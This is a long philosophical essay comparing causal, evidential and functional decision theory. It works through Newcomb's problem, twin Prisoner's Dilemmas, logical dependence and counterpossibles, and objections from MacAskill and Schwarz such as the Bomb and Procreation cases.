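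This reply attributes the agents' winnings partly to their opportunities and partly to their choices. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a 99% accurate predictor. The opaque box is full for 990 of the one-boxers but only 10 of the two-boxers. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, agents who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take only the opaque one. The one-boxers are richer on average because far more of them had a full box.

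Evidential Blackmail gives the causal decision theorist another reason to distrust such comparisons. Among agents that receive the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million, so a payer could ask a refuser why they aren't rich. But if we include agents that never receive a message, the policy of refusing does far better. A critic can consistently compare policies across everyone who might face a problem, and that comparison favours refusing both kinds of blackmail and taking one box. It doesn't support EDT, which recommends paying in both blackmail cases.

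Schwarz likewise argues that success depends on how we measure it. If you see a million dollars in a transparent box, you do better by taking both boxes, as CDT recommends. A comparison over whole lifetimes may favour an agent that blackmailers avoid, but that comparison is relevant to which agent an engineer should build. The best agent to build also depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for following whichever theory the engineer chose. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can earn the most in every problem. They look instead for cases in which an agent loses money that it could have kept by walking away.

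A defender of CDT can't explain the loss in the adversarial offer by saying that the money was reserved for other agents, because at least one box always contains $3. The defender can still point out that an agent that declines, as EDT recommends, usually leaves behind two full boxes and could have made $2 by buying either. But the seller usually fills both boxes only for agents that would decline, and an agent persuaded by this argument to buy would not be one of them. The two sides therefore still disagree about which comparison matters.

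The adversarial offer also has more practical importance than Newcomb's problem. It makes money for the seller, so anyone who can predict a CDT agent has a reason to make it. Nobody is likely to hand out millions as in Newcomb's problem, so someone who accepted that one-boxing was rational might keep following CDT.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two repairs that would keep part of CDT. One is to follow the policy that the agent would have committed to before its first decision. This avoids the certain loss in the two-day version, but not the expected loss in the original offer, which involves only one decision. It also makes irrelevant choices matter. If an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, and a predictor examines the agent on Friday, this rule can require it to take one box on Saturday, even though it would have taken both if it had never faced the peppermint choice.

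The other repair is for the buyer to use several sets of credences, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. The buyer judges each act by the set that makes it look worst. Both purchases then look bad, so the buyer declines, although some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two such complementary bets. In Ahmed's case, an agent that judged each city by the possibility that Death was there would also buy the coin. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would never climb Mount Olympus, because those choices are better on any set of credences.

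## Logical dependence and the question of which systems run the agent's program

A CDT agent takes both boxes, and buys from the seller in the adversarial offer, because it holds the prediction fixed when it compares acts. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the act has no physical influence on the prediction, but they think an agent should take account of another kind of dependence. In their view, an accurate prediction matches the act because both follow from the output of the same decision procedure. If they are right, the predictor's access to the agent's code is relevant when the agent chooses, even in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent would take both boxes whatever it believed about the opaque one.

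### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each, both display 7336, barring a fault. Neither calculator affects the other, yet anyone who sees one display can infer what the other shows, because both compute the same sum.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A plainer name for the tie between the two systems is logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this tie with coincidence, such as a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both being pink. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. They also treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down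 what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else.

Two systems can be logically dependent without sharing a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but if humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe independently discovered arithmetic and built calculators, those calculators would also give the same answers, and no earlier physical event would explain why. When a predictor has copied an agent's code, both relations are present. The code is a physical common cause of the act and the prediction, and both also depend logically on what the code outputs. Proponents of CDT and FDT can accept all this and still disagree about what the agent should hold fixed when it compares its options.

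Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a prediction depends logically on the agent's decision procedure whether the predictor uses a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper, as long as the result accurately represents that procedure. If the model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but doesn't disappear.

### Surgery on the act and surgery on the output

CDT and FDT can both use Pearl's do-operator, but they apply it to different variables:

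- CDT picks the act a with the highest E[U | do(act = a), observations].
- FDT picks the output a with the highest E[U | do(output of this procedure, given these observations = a)].

An FDT agent's model contains variables for mathematical facts as well as physical events. One variable might represent the value of 6288 + 1048. Another represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure, so the model describes the procedure that is using it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a variable for the output without knowing its value. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

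In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the procedure's output to the act and to the prediction. Let p be the CDT agent's credence that the opaque box is full.

| | Surgery on the act (CDT) | Surgery on the output (FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the box is full if the agent takes one | p | 0.99 |
| Chance that the box is full if the agent takes both | p | 0.01 |
| Value of taking one box | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
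| Value of taking both boxes | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

FDT's figures are the same as EDT's, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. No arrow runs from the procedure's output to the cancer, so FDT holds the chance of cancer fixed, as CDT does.

Even after an FDT agent works out that it will take one box and becomes 99% confident that the box is full, it has reason not to take both. To evaluate taking both, the agent supposes that its procedure has a different output, and on that supposition the predictor has probably left the box empty.

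CDT's formula conditions on what the agent has seen, whereas FDT's uses the observation only to select which output to vary. An FDT agent that sees a full transparent box asks what its procedure should output for that input, without assuming that the box would have been full whatever the output.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between twins

CDT applied to decision rules also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so showing what logical dependence adds requires a different case. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and know that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

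*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives two graphs for a version in which the players have identical source code. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause, with one arrow to my decision rule and another to my twin's. Changing my rule here means physically altering the compiled program on my machine, as a technician might, which changes my choice but not my twin's.

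In the logical graph, an arrow runs from my rule to my twin's. Changing my rule now means changing how that source code compiles wherever anyone compiles it, so my twin's rule changes too. Write t for my credence that my twin will cooperate:

| What changes | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| My act | t × $1,000,000 | t × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| My rule, in the physical graph | t × $1,000,000 | t × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
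| My rule, in the logical graph | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

CDT therefore defects even when applied to rules, and FDT cooperates. EDT cooperates using either graph, since my choice is evidence about my twin's.

This result differs from the one in Newcomb's problem partly because of how the modeller draws the graphs. The paper's graph of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the agent's rule to the predictor's forecast. If the predictor works from its own copy of the source code, a detailed physical graph should have the same fork as the twins' graph. CDT applied to the compiled rule would then take both boxes, as it does when an engineer rewrites the robot's code after the copying.

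Yudkowsky and Soares extend the reasoning from twins to groups. Suppose ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and a voter wins $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. A CDT agent votes only if it gives a probability above 0.001 to the other nine all voting. If the agents know that they all follow CDT, each may expect the others not to vote and therefore not vote either. An FDT agent that knows the others reason as it does compares a gain of $999,000 if everyone votes with nothing if nobody does.

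### Does CDT imagine the impossible?

Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake, and a CDT agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If asked what it would have received by taking only the opaque box, the agent says nothing, because the box was empty. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor would then have made a mistake. They think that when agents imagine acting differently, CDT agents break too many correlations and EDT agents preserve too many.

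They find the same fault in Death in Damascus. A CDT agent compares the cities by imagining that its own location changes and Death's doesn't, although the agent believes that Death will be wherever it goes.

Schwarz denies that CDT requires imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent as imagining a different act while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we consider a scenario in which your decision function outputs one-boxing. The predictor is wrong in that scenario, but an ordinary predictor can be wrong.

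Even if the predictor can't err, a causal decision theorist can defend the supposition as they would the do-operator, as a test that only isolates what the act brings about. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for this defence by comparing an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which are tools for evaluating acts and not beliefs about the world. They also accept that both CDT and FDT use impossible scenarios. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, so a CDT agent has to imagine performing an act it can't. An FDT agent has to imagine that a function has an output it doesn't have. They conclude that the important difference is practical, because FDT agents end up richer. The objection that CDT relies on impossible scenarios therefore adds little to the argument from payoffs.

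The two suppositions are also impossible in different ways. The hardware fault that Lewis's recipe requires may break a law of nature, but it doesn't contradict any mathematical truth. FDT requires supposing that the same function, given the same input, gives a different output, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 7337.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they consider this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

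The agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is an ordinary possibility, but this variant runs into the same problem. The predictor has studied the function that the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction matched to the act, the agent would have to imagine that everyone predicting its actual function had predicted as if that function behaved like the new one. The agent would then still be supposing a different output for its actual function.

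Schwarz raises three difficulties about such suppositions:

- Anything follows from a contradiction. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever they can derive from it, including further contradictions. If an agent reasoned this way about its decision function, it could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty, and also that it would leave a million dollars in the box.
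- The agent's probabilities may become incoherent. It presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails what the function really outputs. It can't coherently also be certain that the function outputs something else.
- It is unclear how far the change extends. Suppose FDT outputs B for one problem and B′ for another. If the agent supposes that it outputs A for the first problem, it needs to know whether it may still hold B′ fixed. If it may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

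*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) adds that the nearest world with different arithmetic may be nothing like ours. The laws of physics rely on mathematics, so a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 may contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims, such as that the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either the claim or its negation is probably contradictory. They also think an FDT agent needs to work out only how a prediction of its act would change if its procedure had a different output. People answer similar questions when they notice that someone is predicting them.

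The comparison with mathematicians helps while the agent is still deciding, because it may not know what its function outputs and can consider each possibility. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want an agent that is nearly certain it will take one box to be able to say what would have happened otherwise. That agent has to suppose something it has almost ruled out, and uncertainty alone gives no rule for doing so.

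Their formal proposal supplies a rule by giving the agent a graph, in which setting the output changes only what is downstream of it. The agent doesn't derive all the consequences of a contradiction, so the million dollars and the empty box need not both follow. This answers Schwarz's first difficulty if the graph is correct, but somebody has to decide which arrows to draw.

Schwarz wonders why FDT doesn't instead use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Supposing this would change the forecast of a predictor who had examined what kind of agent it was facing. But it might not change the choice of a twin on the other side of the universe, so it wouldn't support cooperation in every case where FDT recommends cooperating.

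### Learning what depends on an output

CDT and FDT both need a graph. Randomized experiments can reveal the causal arrows in CDT's graph, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that, for FDT, we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of changing a logical variable.

An experiment cannot easily show whether the choices of two robots running the same program are logically dependent. If an experimenter alters the program in one robot, the other behaves as before, so this physical intervention reveals no dependence between them. If she alters both programs together, she has already decided that both robots belong to the intervention, which is what the experiment was supposed to establish. Observing the unaltered robots would show that their choices match, but not whether the match is logical or merely statistical.

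The paper suggests that "updateless" EDT may be an adequate substitute. This theory conditions on the agent's rule instead of its act and leaves out its observations:

E[U | rule = r]

It needs only correlations between rules and payoffs, which an observer could record. It takes one box whether or not the opaque box is made transparent, and it cooperates with a twin. According to the paper, it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. If this is right, an agent could get most of the payoffs claimed for FDT without knowing anything about logical dependence. But it would have to give up the distinction between predictors and lesions that Yudkowsky and Soares used to motivate FDT.

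### Which predictors compute the agent's procedure?

Many predictors have never seen the agent's code. MacAskill imagines that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. A predictor could then beat chance by knowing only where the agent comes from. Others could do so by knowing the agent's past choices or by painting the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour. None of these predictors computes anything like the agent's decision procedure. On the most natural reading of FDT, their success is a statistical correlation, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this is true of most ways of predicting a choice, so FDT would recommend taking one box only in a minority of Newcomb problems.

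MacAskill reports that Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested accepting this result. He objects that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. But someone who wants both to take one box and to smoke has to treat the method as relevant, since the two problems have the same payoff table. Sjölander's comparison of populations also supports taking both boxes in MacAskill's first case, because teaching people a different way to decide wouldn't change where they were born.

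MacAskill next objects that FDT's recommendations change abruptly. Suppose a physical state S makes people inclined to take one box and also directly causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats S like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S affects the box only through a person who looks at S, infers that the agent will take one box, and puts in the money. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. We can imagine a series of cases between these two in which the person understands less and less of what they are doing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change somewhere in the series could reverse what the agent should do.

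A change of advice at a threshold isn't strange in itself. CDT's advice also switches when the credence in backward causation passes 0.001. Suppose logical dependence comes in degrees, so that with probability w the prediction would follow the procedure's output, and otherwise it would stay the same. Taking one box is then better by

w × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This rises smoothly with w and becomes positive at 0.001. But if a system either computes the procedure or doesn't, the value of taking one box jumps by about a million dollars at some point in MacAskill's series. FDT's defenders therefore need to explain how a system can compute a procedure to some degree, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a formula for this. CDT has a similar problem when an agent might be a simulation, because its advice can depend on whether the predictor ran the agent's code or proved what the code would do.

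### Is there a fact about what a machine computes?

MacAskill's deeper objection is that the physical facts don't determine which function a process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign whenever ours would not, and omits it whenever ours would show one. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the sign marks negative numbers in that country, as it does here, the two calculators compute different functions. If it marks positive numbers there, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no fact beyond the two physical processes about which algorithm each calculator is running. FDT would then recommend taking one box under one interpretation of the predictor's machine and both boxes under another.

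The sign alone may not cause FDT much trouble. Under either interpretation, the foreign display reflects the sum. If we could make sense of the sum being 7337, we would expect that display to show −7337. Similarly, a predictor might use a machine that prints "two boxes" whenever the agent's code outputs "one box". If she knows this and fills the box correctly, its contents still depend on the code's output. FDT requires the prediction to vary with the output, which it can do even if the two use different symbols.

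MacAskill expects the problem to affect any account of this dependence, including accounts that allow the two systems to run different algorithms. Most theories of physical computation match physical states to computational ones, and many matchings are possible. Under some matching, part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's procedure. An agent that imagined its procedure giving a different output would then also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to the boxes.

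When a predictor has copied the agent's code, there is a physical reason to prefer one matching over others. She copied the code so that her computer would do what the agent will do, and she uses the computer's output to decide whether to fill the box. Nothing comparable connects the economy to the agent. This helps in cases where the predictor reads source code, but not with calculators built by aliens or in any other case where FDT implies a dependence without a shared physical history.

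Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to specify in general which computations a physical world runs. As she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, infra-Bayesianism began with a problem in the standard analyses of reinforcement learning, which assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. For a realistic learner, it usually isn't. Her theory borrows from imprecise probability, in which an agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian uses.

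The physicalist version applies this to an agent that is uncertain about both the physical world and what programs output. A hypothesis specifies which physical states could occur with which outputs. Roughly, a program counts as running if a different output would have required a different physical state. Adding a minus sign to the displayed sum doesn't change the result of this test, because the display carries the same information about the sum either way.

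The approach replaces a vague question about interpretation with a mathematical one, but it still relies on a counterfactual about what a program outputs. The answer also depends on the hypothesis that links programs to physics, so the physical facts alone don't determine it. Someone who accepts MacAskill's objection could ask what makes one such hypothesis correct rather than another.

### A bomb and a father

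Other objections accept that the dependence exists but dispute FDT's advice. In MacAskill's Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note saying that she had done so. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone's later predictions.

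CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because a procedure that outputs Left almost never faces a bomb and saves $100. By FDT's calculation, Right is better only if avoiding this death is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain what each option will lead to should choose the option with the best outcome, and that FDT violates this principle.

Defenders of FDT can reply that an agent that takes Left will find a bomb there only if the predictor has made her one mistake. They can also point to Parfit's hitchhiker, where the same reasoning seems more attractive. A driver will rescue an agent from the desert if she believes its promise to pay her $1,000 in the city, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the driver is equally accurate about agents that would pay and agents that wouldn't,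 those that would pay lose $10,990 on average and those that wouldn't lose $990,000. But according to both CDT and EDT, the agent shouldn't pay once it is safely in the city.

These cases test whether an agent should take its observations into account more than they test logical dependence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates the two issues:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
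|---|---|---|---|
| CDT applied to acts | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| CDT applied to rules, leaving out observations | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT, conditioning on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT, leaving out observations | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Bomb resembles the transparent boxes. CDT applied to rules would also recommend Left if the prediction physically depends on the rule, and a version of FDT that conditioned on seeing the bomb would recommend Right. Someone could therefore accept logical dependence and still agree with MacAskill about the bomb. In MacAskill's version, the predictor made her forecast by simulating the agent. If the simulated agent saw the same note and cared about the original, even CDT applied to acts could recommend Left.

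Schwarz's Procreation case depends on both features of FDT. You are deciding whether to have children, which would make you miserable, though you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a childless life is worth 10 to you, a life with children is worth 1, and not existing is worth 0, and that you would have a 95% chance of existing if FDT recommended having children but a 5% chance if it recommended against it. FDT then values having children at 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and not having them at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it recommends having them. CDT takes your existence as given, so it recommends not having children.

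In the comments on Schwarz's post, a reader objected that Procreation is inconsistent if every generation is certain to choose alike. Your father would have needed the same reason to have children, as would his father, and the regress has to end with an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz answered that he meant cases where the match is only probable. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but saw no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better in Procreation. A defender could answer that more FDT agents would exist, but it is disputable whether that counts as doing better.

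Schwarz also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares misdescribe FDT. They often write as if it evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. In blackmail cases, though, FDT favours refusing because the agent would then probably never receive a demand. It therefore evaluates refusal mostly by situations in which no refusal takes place. Schwarz recommends stating FDT as a theory about what would happen if the agent's decision procedure had a certain output, and dropping any claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Its defenders would then no longer have to claim that an empty box would contain a million if you took it alone.

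### Choosing as a body or as an algorithm

Two people can agree on every physical fact about the twins and still disagree about how many agents are choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* reports such a distinction by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, taken from *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger's 2021 record of a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy. On the physical view, an agent chooses for itself, here and now, while on the algorithmic view it chooses for all agents like it in situations like this one. Garrabrant treats this distinction as separate from whether a theory is causal or evidential and whether it conditions on observations.

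The distinction appears to make no difference to EDT, because evidence about what I will do is also evidence about what agents like me do, and vice versa. But for a theory that intervenes on a variable, the distinction determines whether my twin's choice stays fixed. FDT can therefore look like CDT applied to rules if the agent regards itself as an algorithm.

Algorithmic agents earn $1,000,000 each in the twins' game and physical ones earn $1,000, but this difference doesn't by itself justify the algorithmic view. A "genetic" decision theory could count identical twins as one agent because they have the same genes. An agent that followed it would cooperate with its identical twin, and if both followed it they would also earn $1,000,000 each, but nobody would conclude from this that people are their genes.

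The obvious reply is that genetic decision theory makes false predictions. Identical twins often choose differently, so an agent that assumed they choose alike would sometimes cooperate with a twin who defects. Two working copies of a program given the same input do choose alike. This is a good reason to prefer the algorithmic view to the genetic one, but it concerns accuracy, not payoffs. It also doesn't refute the physical view, because a CDT agent can predict its twin's choice just as accurately. The CDT agent rejects only the further claim that it is choosing for both of them.

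The algorithmic view is easiest to state for a program that knows its own source code. Such a program can define the consequences of an act as whatever follows from the statement that its code outputs that act. Humans don't know their own code, and may not have anything that counts as code. A person facing Newcomb's problem therefore can't write down the statement whose consequences they should consider under FDT, and may not know which other people or machines would have to behave differently if they did.

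People may not need such a complete description, because the procedure that matters can be much smaller than a whole mind. Two strangers who both work out which of two payoffs is larger will usually get the same answer, though neither could predict what the other would draw on a blank sheet of paper. An agent could use FDT for a simple calculation like this even if it couldn't describe the rest of its thinking. But many people who hesitate over Newcomb's problem rely on their memories, their temperament and arguments they have just heard, and it is much harder to say what would count as another instance of that procedure.

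The physical view has a similar problem, since no agent knows every detail of its own body and CDT doesn't say which physical event is the act. But a CDT agent often needs only a rough answer. A person who can't say whether their act is a brain event or a hand movement can still be confident that neither affects a box filled yesterday. Once a modeller has picked an event, experiments can show what depends on it.

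FDT requires the modeller to identify the agent's procedure and everything else that computes it. A rough answer is less useful here, because including or leaving out the predictor in Newcomb's problem changes the value of taking one box by almost a million dollars. But FDT handles some cases that are awkward for CDT. When three servers vote on how to move a robot's arm, or a predictor runs the agent's code three times and follows the majority, changing one output makes no difference if the other two stay the same. An FDT agent that knows all three run its procedure varies them together, so it doesn't have to decide which of them is making the choice.
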